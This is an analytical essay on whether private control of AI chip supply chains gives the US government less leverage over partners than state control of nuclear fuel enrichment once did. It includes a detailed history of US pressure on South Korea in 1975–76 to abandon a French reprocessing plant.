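# Private control of AI chips and state control of nuclear fuel as sources of US leverage over partners

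## Who controls the supply, and what coercion requires

In the first decades of civilian nuclear power, friendly states that needed enriched reactor fuel usually bought it from the United States. Today, states that want to train or run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely mostly on chips that American companies design. Both kinds of dependence may give Washington leverage over its partners, meaning the allies and other friendly states that rely on US supply.

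The two supplies differ most in who owns them. The US government owned the plants that turned uranium into reactor fuel. Companies own the machines, factories, designs and data centres behind AI, and two of the most important companies are foreign. A government that wants to threaten a partner's chip supply therefore has to work through firms whose revenue comes from selling chips. Whether this greatly reduces US leverage depends partly on how the supply chains are laid out and partly on what makes a threat effective.

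### From ore to reactor, and from machine to data centre

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction in an ordinary reactor. Most power reactors need fuel containing 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. Mining companies dig the ore, mills reduce it to a concentrated powder, and a chemical plant converts the powder into a gas. An enrichment plant then raises the share of uranium-235. A manufacturer presses the enriched uranium into pellets, seals them in metal rods and ships the rods to the power station.

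Enrichment was the chokepoint in the nuclear fuel supply because buyers needed it and very few suppliers controlled it. Many countries had uranium ore, but enriching it took huge plants and a great deal of electricity. The same technology can make material for bombs, so governments kept it to themselves. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, a federal agency, owned the American plants, and most buyers outside the communist bloc had no other supplier. A country could avoid this dependence by building reactors that run on natural uranium, as Canada did, but it had to choose that design before construction.

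The AI chip supply chain starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that factories use for the most advanced chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of those chips, according to *How governments are weaponising the private sector*, an interview with the political economist Cornelia Woll. TSMC manufactures to its customers' designs. Its best-known customer in AI is Nvidia, an American company that designs processors but has no chip factories. Nvidia's buyers install the finished chips by the thousand in data centres. Many of these buyers are hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run very large data centres and rent out computing, so a ministry or a start-up can use an advanced AI chip without owning one.

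| Supply | Stage | Main owners |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel, 1960s | Mining and milling | Private and state companies in several countries |
| Reactor fuel, 1960s | Enrichment | US government, for most buyers outside the communist bloc |
| Reactor fuel, 1960s | Fuel manufacture | Mostly private companies |
| Reactor fuel, 1960s | Power station | Private and state electricity utilities |
| AI computing, today | Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) |
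| AI computing, today | Chip factories | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| AI computing, today | Chip design | Nvidia (United States) |
| AI computing, today | Data centres | Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other cloud companies |

Trade figures are a poor guide to who holds power in the chip supply chain. Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, split the industry into four linked networks: design, raw materials, manufacturing equipment and assembled chips. The United States accounted for 13 per cent of world trade in assembled chips in 2019, and they find it marginal in every network except design. But its position in design let it restrict who could buy chips that other countries made. The Atomic Energy Commission could withhold nuclear fuel by declining to sell it, whereas the US government has to tell a company not to sell its chips, usually by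 requiring an export licence, which is government permission for a sale abroad that the rules otherwise forbid.

### Withholding a good is not yet coercion

Beaumier and Cartwright discuss restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei, on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, and, from October 2022, on China's technology sector as a whole. The 2022 controls are a case of denial, in which the supplier withholds a good to keep the buyer from having it, whatever policies the buyer adopts. They succeed to the extent that China has fewer advanced chips than it otherwise would.

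Coercion means threatening to withhold something a state needs in order to change its policy. If it works, the state changes its policy and keeps receiving chips. The same licensing rule can also serve denial, which means keeping chips from a state, so the two are easy to confuse. A government may be good at the enforcement that denial requires and still be bad at coercion, because coercion requires the partner to believe both that refusing will probably bring a cut and that complying will probably prevent one.

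Governments are not very good at coercion. *When Do Threats Work?* (Pauly 2025), the introduction to a book on coercion over nuclear weapons programmes, gives success rates for US threats of 18, 29 or 31 per cent, depending on who is counting. These figures cover US threats in general, so they do not provide an estimate for threats to a friendly buyer's chip supply. But they are a reason not to assume that a heavily dependent partner will give way.

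### The company between the state and its target

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the most influential account of how a state turns a supply network into power. Global networks of money, information and production tend to grow around a few hubs, because firms gain from scale and from joining the network that others already use. Businesses build these hubs for profit or convenience, but a state with authority over one can later use it against others, which Farrell and Newman call "weaponized interdependence". The state can watch what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect).

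The main example is SWIFT, a cooperative that banks founded in the 1970s to replace telegrams and telex for payment messages. By 2016 it served some 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries. The United States and its European allies could cut a country's banks off from it, as long as they agreed to do so.

To coerce others through a network hub, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to use that jurisdiction. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could collect information from the internet companies on its soil but had no institutions for ordering them to cut other states out of the network. Where hubs lie in several countries, the governments concerned may have to act together, which matters for chips because their supply chain runs through the Netherlands and Taiwan. Enriched uranium in the 1960s better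 fits an older idea that Farrell and Newman distinguish from their own, in which a state buys a good from another state and has no substitute supplier.

Companies play a fairly small role in this theory. Farrell and Newman acknowledge that a government may face "powerful domestic pushback", but in their account the firms at the hubs mostly obey the law. *Digital corporate autonomy* (Broeders, Sukumar and colleagues, 2025) quotes their later concession that they had treated businesses as "passive transmitters of state policy".

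Gjesvik (2022), in *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence*, presses this objection with a study of transatlantic internet cables, based on industry records, conferences and 28 interviews. Around 2000, consortiums of telephone companies laid the cables. One, TAT-14, had 48 owners, many wholly or partly state-owned. Since the 2010s, hyperscalers have paid for a growing share of new cables and chosen routes to suit their own data centres. The network was geographically centralised in both periods, but Gjesvik argues that governments lost authority over it because the new owners have more bargaining power and fewer informal ties to the state. In this account, whether a state can use a company's network depends on which of them has more power over the other, how far their interests and values agree, what the technology permits, and whether people regard the state's demand as legitimate.

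The cable study is more relevant to surveillance than to cutting off a customer, so it does not establish how a chip company would behave. It does show that concentration alone is weak evidence of whether the state or the owner is in control.

In *Economic statecraft with Chinese characteristics* (2010), William Norris, a political scientist who studies China, examines when a state can control the commercial actors it wants to use. Norris names five conditions that help: the state and the firms share goals, the state itself is united, the firms are few, the bureaucracy has resources, and the firms report directly to the state. Even China often falls short of these conditions. A Cato Institute summary of Norris's later book describes state-owned enterprises that Beijing controls on paper, while local and national officials pursue different goals. State ownership helps, but it does not guarantee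 that a government can use a company as it wants.

By Norris's five conditions, the old enrichment business was about as controllable as a supplier can be, because its single owner was part of the government. The chip chain does well on only one of the five, which is that it has few crucial firms, so officials know which ones to approach. Norris and Gjesvik disagree on whether this helps the government, because Gjesvik expects companies to resist more successfully when a few of them loom large in the national economy. Chen and Evers (2023) give some reason to take Gjesvik's view seriously in *'Wars without Gun Smoke'*, which finds that high-value businesses in the dominant power tend to oppose their own government's economic statecraft because they bear its costs. The firms whose products would make the most frightening threat therefore also have the most to lose from carrying it out.

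### When a partner gives in

A small model helps to trace what company resistance does to a threat. It is an aid to exposition, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose Washington threatens to cut off a partner's supply unless the partner drops some policy. Let D be the partner's loss if supply stops, V the value it puts on the policy, p the chance of a cutoff if it refuses, and q the chance of a cutoff if it complies. All four are the partner's own estimates. The threat's credibility is p. Assurance, the partner's confidence that supply will continue if it complies, is high when q is low.

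A partner that refuses keeps its policy and expects to lose p × D. A partner that complies gives up V and still expects to lose q × D. Complying is the better choice when

(p − q) × D > V

If D = 100, V = 30, p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the left side is 0.5 × 100 = 50. This exceeds 30, so the partner complies.

Suppose the supplier lobbies against the cut, warns of lost sales and finds allies in Congress, and the partner notices. If p falls to 0.35, the left side is 0.25 × 100 = 25, which is less than 30, so the partner refuses. It does so even though it is as dependent as before and still thinks a cut is more than three times as likely after refusal as after compliance. With these values of D and V, the partner complies only if the gap between p and q is wider than 0.3, and the supplier's resistance has narrowed it to 0.25.

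Unreliable supply also weakens coercion. If p is back at 0.6 but q rises to 0.35, because the partner has seen deliveries slip or export rules change for reasons unrelated to its conduct, the result is again 25. The partner refuses because the supply may stop even if it gives up its policy.

Realistically, such troubles would hit a defiant partner too. If there is an even chance that supply fails for some unrelated reason, the probability of losing supply after refusing (p) rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the probability after complying (q) rises from 0.1 to 0.55. Refusal is now riskier than before, but the gap between p and q has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, which is too small for the threat to work. Denial is the limiting case, in which the supplier withholds the good whatever the buyer does. Then p equals q, the left side is zero, and the buyer will not concede, however dependent it is.

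The weight on q in the model comes from research on assurances. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that a threat has to leave its target a choice. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), add that a stronger state makes more believable threats but also gives its target more reason to fear that compliance will only invite the next demand. They tested this on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imagined crisis in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to Japanese-administered islands. Greater Chinese power made the threat more credible and the assurance less so, while a record of keeping an earlier bargain made the assurance more credible. The experiment supports the general reasoning but provides little evidence about chips, because its participants were members of the public imagining a military rival rather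 than officials weighing a friendly supplier.

Pauly finds the same weakness in the case of South Africa. In the 1970s and 1980s, foreign governments pressed the country both to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and to end apartheid. Its leaders concluded that giving way on the nuclear question would not bring relief from sanctions, so they held out. South Africa was not an ally, but coercing an ally also requires an assurance. Gene Gerzhoy, whose argument Miller (2016) reviews, holds that a patron can keep an ally from building nuclear weapons only if it pairs the threat of military abandonment with an assurance.

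Private ownership can strengthen or weaken assurance. A company may fail a compliant partner by sending scarce chips to a customer who pays more, a risk that no promise from Washington covers. But a company that badly wants the partner's business also has a strong reason to resist an undeserved cut. The worked example held q at 0.1 while resistance lowered p to 0.35. If the same resistance also lowered q below 0.05, the left side would rise back above 30 and the partner would comply.

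## How the US government turned nuclear fuel into leverage

In the 1970s, a foreign electricity company that wanted American reactor fuel needed several approvals, each from a US public body. The table shows what each body could refuse in 1975, when Washington tried to use these controls on South Korea.

| What the buyer needed | Who could refuse it in 1975 |
|---|---|
| Agreement for cooperation between the two governments | The President; Congress, during a waiting period |
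| Enrichment contract | The Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over the Atomic Energy Commission's plants |
| Export licences for the reactor and its fuel | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, after hearing from the State Department and other agencies |
| Consent to reprocess used fuel | The executive branch, under the agreement for cooperation |
| A loan to pay for the reactor | The Export-Import Bank; in practice, the banking committees of Congress |

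### From the enrichment plant to the reactor

The Atomic Energy Commission's three enrichment plants, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio, originally supplied material for bombs. By the 1960s they could enrich far more uranium than the armed forces needed, and the commission offered the spare capacity to reactor owners at home and abroad.

Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the United States had to conclude an agreement for cooperation with the buyer's government before any major nuclear export. The President had to approve the agreement and find in writing that it would not create an unreasonable risk to the common defence and security. The agreement then went before a committee of Congress for 30 days. In 1974 Congress doubled this waiting period to 60 days for agreements that covered large reactors and gave itself the power to reject them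 by a vote of both houses.

In return for nuclear supplies, the partner promised to use them only for peaceful purposes and to accept safeguards, which meant accounting for its nuclear material and allowing inspections to check that none was missing. American inspectors did this work at first, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gradually took over. South Korea signed its first agreement in 1956. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) reports that the country received six kilograms of low-enriched uranium for training reactors and that the United States kept control over the used fuel. South Korea could not enrich or reprocess American-supplied material without US consent.

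An agreement for cooperation allowed trade, but to get fuel an electricity company had to sign a separate contract with the commission. From 1969, customers could supply their own natural uranium and pay the commission to enrich it. The contracts ran for many years, and from 1973 new customers had to commit about eight years before the first delivery. Long contracts reassured buyers about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a reactor. They also made it more awkward for Washington to cut off fuel, because doing so would break its own contract.

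A cut in fuel supply would also take time to hurt. An ordinary power reactor replaces only a quarter to a third of its fuel at each refuelling, so a company that loses a shipment usually has months to look for another.

In January 1975 a reorganisation by Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the enrichment plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over export licensing. The regulator's five members did not take day-to-day orders from the President, so diplomats now needed its agreement to promise a partner its next fuel shipment.

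Washington kept some control over the fuel after it had left the reactor. Used fuel contains plutonium, and partners generally needed US consent to extract it by reprocessing American-supplied fuel. Washington could block this by refusing consent, without interrupting the supply of new fuel.

The last control was over financing. The Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that lends to foreign buyers of American goods, funded many reactor sales. A country could have an agreement, a fuel contract and a licence and still be unable to afford the power station without a loan.

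### South Korea and the French plant

South Korea had no working power reactor in 1975. The American company Westinghouse was building the country's first, Kori-1, and Seoul wanted American credit for a second, Kori-2. President Park Chung-hee also wanted the means to make nuclear weapons. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of 28 declassified documents, dates the secret weapons program, the 890 Project, to the early 1970s. President Nixon's 1970 decision to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea was a likely trigger.

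Park's government had no source of plutonium, and by late 1974 American officials had learned that it was negotiating with France for a reprocessing plant. South Korean officials called the plant a small facility for study and training. In October 1975 Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, told the South Korean ambassador that a year of uninterrupted operation could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for three Nagasaki-type bombs. The ambassador conceded that this point was "devastating".

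The State Department began by asking Seoul, in June 1975, to confirm that the agreement for cooperation gave the United States a veto over reprocessing fuel from American-built reactors. The first fuel for Kori-1 was due in August and still needed an export licence. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a set of State Department memoranda from that summer by Habib, Vest and Lord, shows that officials linked the licence to the veto. They would recommend the licence to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission once Seoul had confirmed the veto, which it did on 21 July.

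The American legal case for a veto over reprocessing was weak. Agreements of the period commonly let a partner reprocess once both governments had determined that safeguards would work, which gave Washington a narrower right than a general veto. In a memorandum to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, two White House staff members, Lodal and Elliott, called the American reading "our tortured interpretation". South Korea accepted that reading in about six weeks. Its acceptance is the best evidence in the case that fuel gave Washington leverage, though the link between the licence and the veto appears in an internal plan, and the South Koreans may never have heard it as a threat.

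Canada, which was negotiating to sell South Korea a reactor, obtained a similar right over its fuel. The French plant would then have needed permission to process any American or Canadian fuel. American officials still wanted to stop the plant, because Seoul might find used fuel elsewhere or renounce its safeguards in a crisis, and by then it would have the plant.

### The credit threat

The US could not use its fuel rights to stop the reprocessing plant, so it turned to credit. South Korea had asked the Export-Import Bank for $249 million in financing to buy the Kori-2 reactor, made up of a $132 million loan and $117 million in guarantees. The bank's president, William Casey, had agreed to tell the congressional banking committees 25 days before signing that the administration was satisfied with the arrangements for the used fuel. Thomas Rees, who chaired the relevant House subcommittee,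 wrote to Casey on 24 June that without a South Korean commitment not to acquire its own reprocessing plant, the subcommittee would "likely find it most inadvisable to proceed". The Senate committee had similar concerns.

This letter let the State Department present the loss of the loan as a prediction about Congress. On 30 June, the US Department of State (1975) drafted instructions for the ambassador to warn that Congress "may well" disapprove the loan. Officials had decided to stay vague about any other American action. A threat in this form was fairly credible, because Seoul could not expect to change Congress's mind by winning over the ambassador. It also offered Seoul some assurance, since cancelling the plant would remove Congress's objection.

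Kissinger did not accept the first proposal for approaching South Korea. The officials behind it guessed that he thought it put undue pressure on "an already uncertain ally". An earlier White House memorandum, Lodal and Elliott's *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, raised the more basic problem that the State Department had "implicitly" assumed a quarrel over reprocessing would not affect the defence relationship. Park wanted a weapons option because he doubted American protection, and pressure from Washington might deepen that doubt.

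Kissinger approved a revised version in August. Habib and his colleagues judged the chances of success "reasonably good", because Seoul understood the economic stakes and would put its power programme first. This soon proved too hopeful. On 4 September Richard Sneider, the American ambassador, reported that the deputy prime minister expected "very serious confrontation" if the Americans persisted (US Department of State, 1975). South Korean officials were so afraid of President Park's reaction that they had not told him about the request. They resented the "arm-twisting" and asked why Japan could reprocess when South Korea could not. Sneider, who had advised against "pussy-footing" in the spring, now preferred to look for a compromise.

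South Korea refused on 8 September and again on 23 October. Ambassador Sneider reported the second refusal by the South Korean government (ROKG) in the US Department of State's *ROKG Rejects Our Representations on Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975). He had told the acting foreign minister that Congress might reject the Kori-2 loan and the fuel supply, and that its reaction "could apply in many areas" where South Korea needed American support. The minister replied that the United States could find a way to cooperate if it had the will.

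Two months of warnings about a $249 million credit had therefore failed. South Korean leaders may have valued the plant more than the loan, or they may have doubted that they would lose the loan. American officials leaned towards the second explanation. In *Korean Reprocessing*, a memorandum to Kissinger of 18 November, Habib and Lord (1975) saw "an element of bluff" in Seoul's position and thought its leaders expected Washington to back down eventually. In the first section's model, that expectation corresponds to a low p, the partner's estimate of the chance that refusal will bring a cut.

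French companies were also discussing the sale of two reactors to South Korea. Habib and Lord acknowledged that American leverage shrank "to the extent that alternate sources of nuclear supply are available". With another supplier available, losing the American loan would delay the power programme but not end it. France might also win the Kori-2 contract, which Westinghouse expected to get.

### Raising the pressure

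US officials disagreed about what to do next. Sneider suggested a moratorium of two or three years, with a hint that the United States understood South Korea's interest in a later weapons option. The State Department's scientific bureau was willing to accept the plant under American inspection. The East Asian and political-military bureaus wanted it cancelled, but disagreed about whether to approach the prime minister or Park first. Government ownership of the enrichment plants did not settle such arguments, which fits Norris's point that the state has to be united before it can use a supplier.

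Habib and Lord recommended a firmer demand. Sneider would tell Seoul that if it went ahead with the plant, the administration would itself withdraw the request for the $249 million. He would also confirm that South Korea could not reprocess American fuel and say that the plant could seriously affect future nuclear cooperation between the two governments.

Their memorandum also specified that the approach did not involve breaking existing contracts ("e.g. fuel supply for Kori-1 and 2"), ending all private American nuclear trade with South Korea, or threatening the political and security relationship. So at the height of the dispute, senior officials chose not to put at risk the two things South Korea most needed to keep, its contracted reactor fuel and its security relationship with the United States.

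The documents separated the alliance from the nuclear dispute less clearly than this suggests. Talking points attached to the same memorandum instructed the American envoy to say that the mere perception of an independent plutonium capability "could seriously affect our political and security relationships". An official in Washington could call this a prediction about public opinion, but a South Korean minister might well have heard it as a threat, with North Korea across the border and South Vietnam having fallen seven months earlier.

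Kissinger approved the tougher approach and parallel approaches to Canada and France on 2 December. Sneider met the prime minister on 8 December. Habib, who was in Seoul, then pressed Park's secretary-general to cancel the contract, as the embassy reported to the US Department of State (1975).

A South Korean vice minister responded by asking in detail what nuclear help the United States would give in exchange. Kissinger suspected a delaying tactic. In the US Department of State's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), a cable of 19 December, he told Sneider to go to Park if no favourable answer came, and to make Seoul face the "fundamental political issue" of whether it would proceed over profound American objections. Washington was willing to discuss help with fuel manufacturing and other projects, but it wanted an assurance of cancellation before going into detail, while Seoul wanted the details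 first.

### France, Canada and the cancellation

France resisted less than its commercial interest might suggest. French officials had said in the summer that they would not object if South Korea cancelled, as long as the supplier, Saint-Gobain, recovered its costs of about $4 million. They also agreed not to hurry the deal. US officials had no good way to pay, since Congress would see a direct payment as buying the French off, and they expected Seoul to cover the costs.

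Kissinger limited what he asked of France. The December cable says the United States was not trying to keep France out of the South Korean market for reactors and fuel manufacturing. This made it easier to get France to cooperate, but it also left Seoul with another possible supplier of reactors. Choi and Lee find that French policy was also divided, and that the French atomic energy commission worked closely with Seoul to help it get as much as possible from Washington before giving up the programme.

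Canada had already used a reactor sale to press South Korea to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea ratified it in April 1975, and Se Young Jang, who has studied the decision, finds that Canadian pressure mattered more than American pressure. The South Korean government had reached a consensus for ratification by early March, before Washington had pushed hard.

The Canadian sale came up again at the end, when Sneider met Nam, the deputy prime minister, on 14 January 1976. The US Department of State (1976) relayed their conversation to its embassy in Ottawa. Nam said that his government had come a "long way" towards reversing its position but still needed assurances about what the United States would do in return. His greatest concern was the Canadian reactor. The deadline for signing was 26 January, and a team of American officials would arrive only on the 22nd. Nam warned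 that Park's office would hold the United States responsible if Canada refused to sign because Seoul had not yet cancelled the reprocessing plant. Sneider replied that Canada made its own decisions and competed with American reactor sellers.

South Korea gave up the French plant that month. The National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part II* (2017) attributes this to cooperation among Canada, France and the United States. The Kori-2 sale went ahead, and Westinghouse built the reactor.

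### How much fuel, credit and the alliance explain

South Korea's need for fuel explains its first concession best. Seoul confirmed an American veto that the agreement did not clearly provide, while the first fuel load for Kori-1 was awaiting a licence. The need for fuel explains much less of the cancellation, because South Korea had no running reactor that a cut in supply could have shut down. Sneider said in October that Congress might stop the fuel, but the administration then ruled out breaking the fuel contracts.

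Credit mattered more, but it was not enough by itself, since the demand that failed in September and October already came with a warning about the loan. By January, however, the administration had said that it would withdraw the credit request itself, the Canadian reactor sale was in doubt, and France was wavering over the plant. Nam's worry about 26 January suggests that Seoul took the danger to its power programme seriously.

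The alliance was a factor throughout, though mostly an implicit one. Choi and Lee describe a body of research that treats it as the main factor. In that account, Park started the programme when American protection seemed to weaken, and stopped when President Ford promised to keep troops and tactical nuclear weapons in South Korea while also trying to impose sanctions. According to Hayes, Moon and Bruce in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, the CIA later thought that Park had ended the French talks to avoid friction in the alliance. Choi and Lee add that Seoul was bargaining as well as yielding. It had signalled that it would stop in return for concessions, and it delayed the announcement while it discussed what Washington would offer.

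The alliance probably mattered more than the credit in Park's final decision, because his government feared abandonment by the United States and had twice refused to give way when the loan was the main thing at stake. Credit and reactor sales gave Washington a specific penalty with a date attached, which it could mention without threatening to withdraw troops. But the warnings about credit, reactors and the wider relationship all grew stronger in the same six weeks, so their effects are hard to separate. The records are mostly American, and Burr notes that South Korean records of Park's own decisions may not exist.

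The result was also limited. Park cancelled the plant in January 1976 but, by the CIA's account, did not suspend the weapons programme until December. Lodal and Elliott had predicted that even a successful approach would leave "the basic incentives for ROK nuclear weapons development" in place.

### Congress makes the threat more automatic

In 1975, much of the American threat depended on what Kissinger would approve and two banking committees would accept. Congress then began to write penalties into law. The Symington Amendment of 1976 and the Glenn Amendment of 1977 required the United States to end economic and military aid to many states that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology, unless the President granted a waiver.

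The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 set conditions on US nuclear supply. New agreements for cooperation had to give the United States a right of consent over reprocessing, so officials would no longer need a strained interpretation to claim one. A partner without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, including those that used no American material. If such a partner exploded a nuclear device or broke its safeguards, the United States could demand the return of the material it had supplied and had to stop nuclear exports to that partner unless the President waived the rule.

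The Act also specified who could stop a shipment. The executive branch first had to judge that the export would not harm American security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then checked the export against the Act's criteria. If the commission refused, the President could authorise the export anyway, and Congress could overrule the President by a vote of both houses.

A dispute with India tested this procedure in 1980. The United States had promised in 1963 to fuel India's Tarapur power station, but India would not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. US regulators refused two shipments, and President Carter overrode them. The House voted to block the fuel, but the Senate let it through by 48 to 46.

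Stricter law probably made refusal look more dangerous to a partner, because a president who wanted to be lenient now had to act openly and defend a waiver. It also made compliance less safe. Congress had changed the conditions of supply for countries with existing agreements, and the Act required the President to renegotiate those agreements, so a partner that had kept every promise could still be asked to make new ones. In the earlier model, the law raised p but also gave partners a reason to raise q.

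### Dependence before a programme starts

South Korea's retreat appears to show that pressure can stop a programme already under way, but Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions succeed mostly by deterring states from starting one. According to the paper, a selection effect explains why American sanctions have not halted nuclear weapons programmes in progress since the late 1970s. Leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they begin. Those whose countries depend heavily on the United States have the most to lose, so they hold back if they believe the threat. The leaders who go ahead tend to run isolated, inward-looking regimes on which sanctions have little effect.

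Counting only imposed sanctions can hide how often the prospect of sanctions works. Suppose 20 governments would like a bomb. Fifteen depend on the United States and drop the idea because they expect sanctions. The other five go ahead, and none stops when Washington imposes sanctions. The count shows no successes in five attempts, although the prospect of sanctions stopped 15 programmes out of 20. The low success rates for US threats in the first section may likewise understate what dependence achieves, because they leave out demands that Washington never had to make.

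Miller tests the argument with a statistical analysis of a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of US sanctions against nuclear proliferation, and case studies of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. Dependence includes both economic and security ties to the United States. In the late 1970s, legislation made the threat of sanctions credible and Washington began to impose them regularly. Miller finds that from then on the threat deterred dependent states from starting weapons programmes and contributed to a fall in the rate at which states pursued the bomb.

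South Korea fits this account fairly well. It was highly dependent when it began the 890 Project, but it began before the legislation, and in 1975 its leaders still seemed to think the Americans were bluffing. Its retreat in January 1976 fits slightly less well, since Washington made a threat believable without the later laws.

Other changes at about the same time seriously complicate Miller's argument. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gained members during the 1970s, and from 1975 the main nuclear exporters agreed common limits on selling sensitive technology. A dependent state may have started no weapons programme in 1985 because it feared American sanctions, or because nobody would sell it a reprocessing plant. Only about twenty states have seriously pursued nuclear weapons, so a statistical comparison of programme starts before and after the late 1970s rests on few cases.

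Countries that depend on the United States also tend to have its protection. A country with American troops on its soil has more to lose from sanctions and less need for a bomb. The comparison over time partly addresses this objection, because South Korea and Taiwan had American protection in the early 1970s and still started weapons programmes. It is weaker evidence if American protection later became more dependable, as Ford's promises to Seoul were meant to ensure.

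Etel Solingen's related explanation, as Choi and Lee summarise it, puts less weight on specific sanctions. She argues that South Korea, Japan and Taiwan gave up the nuclear option because they relied on a US-led world market, and the security benefits of a bomb did not seem worth the risk of losing access to that market. Miller and Solingen both expect trade-dependent states to avoid seeking nuclear weapons, but Solingen's explanation implies that the nonproliferation laws of the late 1970s should have mattered less, because the market was already valuable before Congress passed them.

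Miller's idea of dependence combines trade with security, which is its main limitation for the question of supply. South Korea relied on the United States for fuel, loans and a security guarantee at the same time, so its case cannot show how well a threat to withhold fuel would have worked on a country that needed nothing else from Washington.

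## Private interests inside the nuclear supply system

Private companies designed and sold the reactors and made most of the fuel rods, although South Korea bargained almost entirely with American officials in 1975. Union Carbide also ran the government's enrichment plants at Oak Ridge and Paducah under contract, and Goodyear ran the one at Portsmouth. From 1971 the White House wanted industry to build and own the next enrichment plants as well.

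### Reactor sellers and public credit

By the end of the 1960s, Westinghouse had sold eight power reactors to seven foreign countries and General Electric had sold eleven to eight countries, according to *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, a study for the Department of Energy (Neff and Jacoby 1979). These reactors ran on enriched uranium, so each private sale tied another electricity company to the US government's enrichment plants, usually for decades.

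The buyer also needed a loan. The Export-Import Bank began financing reactor exports in 1959, and the sellers worked hard to keep that financing available. *Korea* (Hayes, Shorrock and Zarsky, 1984) reports that private banks would not lend for South Korea's first reactor. The Export-Import Bank, which had doubts about the South Korean economy, agreed to lend only after Westinghouse and the US Agency for International Development lobbied it. In July 1969 William Rogers, the secretary of state, told the embassy to warn Seoul that the bank would not put equivalent money into other projects if a non-American company won the contract. Westinghouse won it a few months later. The company's president then thanked the head of the bank for assurances that would help "to firmly keep this order for U.S. industry".

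The article appeared in a magazine that campaigned against large corporations, and its description of the bank's lending as an industry bailout is an opinion. The cable and the letter are better evidence. They show that Washington threatened to withhold credit from a partner to benefit a company, six years before the dispute over the French reprocessing plant. When officials used reactor credit against that plant in 1975, they put Westinghouse's next order at risk with a tool the company had helped to create.

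According to Hayes and colleagues, the bank committed $4.7 billion in loans and guarantees for nuclear exports to Asia between 1973 and 1982, almost half of it for South Korea. This gave Washington more financing it could withhold, but withholding it would also hurt American companies more, because their home market was shrinking. From 1976 to 1978, US utilities cancelled at least as many planned reactors as they ordered.

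Westinghouse and General Electric had licensed their reactor designs to foreign companies that later competed with them. Framatome in France began by building reactors under a Westinghouse licence, and AEG in West Germany used one from General Electric. American companies won 86 per cent of reactor exports outside the communist bloc in 1970–1973 but less than half in 1974–1979, according to *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980), a report by GAO, the auditing agency of Congress. GAO could not determine how far US non-proliferation policy had affected exports.

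US export controls may have lost American companies some reactor sales. In 1976 General Electric made the lowest bid for reactors in South Africa but lost to a French group. Neff and Jacoby suggest that the company may have lost because it could not guarantee fuel and parts that needed US licences. In 1975 West Germany had agreed to supply Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing technology as part of a deal for up to eight reactors. US policy barred American companies from matching that offer. Partners that could buy from other suppliers had less reason to accept American conditions.

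### The government closes its order book

The government did more than any company to weaken its own hold on foreign fuel buyers. In May 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission tightened its contracts so it could plan new capacity around firm orders. Customers needing their first fuel between mid-1978 and mid-1982 had until 30 June 1974 to sign, and more applied than the three plants could serve. In a 1975 report to a House committee, GAO measured the orders by the generating capacity the fuel would support.

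| Position on 30 June 1974 | US customers | Foreign customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contracts | 205,000 MW (208 reactors) | 68,000 MW (99 reactors) | 273,000 MW |
| Requests still waiting | 16,000 MW (15 reactors) | 75,000 MW (78 reactors) | 91,000 MW |
| Total demand | 221,000 MW | 143,000 MW | 364,000 MW |

The commission could support about 290,000 megawatts, or 320,000 if it fed more natural uranium into the plants. Even the higher figure was 44,000 megawatts short of demand.

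The commission stopped signing contracts in June 1974, except with Egypt, Israel and Iran, because President Nixon had promised them fuel. It then had to ration the remaining supply. Until then it had served customers of every nationality in the order they applied, partly because favouritism would undermine confidence in American supply. Keeping to that order would have given Japan 25 of the 27 standard contracts it wanted, and western Europe only one of 33. After consulting the State Department, the commission moved five of Japan's contracts to France, West Germany and Spain, and a sixth to Puerto Rico. Because the government owned the plants, it could adjust supply to suit its diplomacy, but doing so gave Japan a reason to trust the supply less.

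In August the commission offered the remaining 45 foreign applicants contracts that would take effect only if regulators let reactors reuse plutonium as fuel, which would reduce demand for enriched uranium. Nixon promised to supply these customers regardless of what the regulators decided. The commission then closed its books to new long-term orders and said it expected private industry to meet needs after 1982, although no company had yet committed to building a plant.

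Buyers took up 27 of the 45 conditional offers. By the end of 1977 they had terminated 25 of the 27, in some cases because they had obtained a standard contract from another customer. The other two, both South Korean, became standard contracts.

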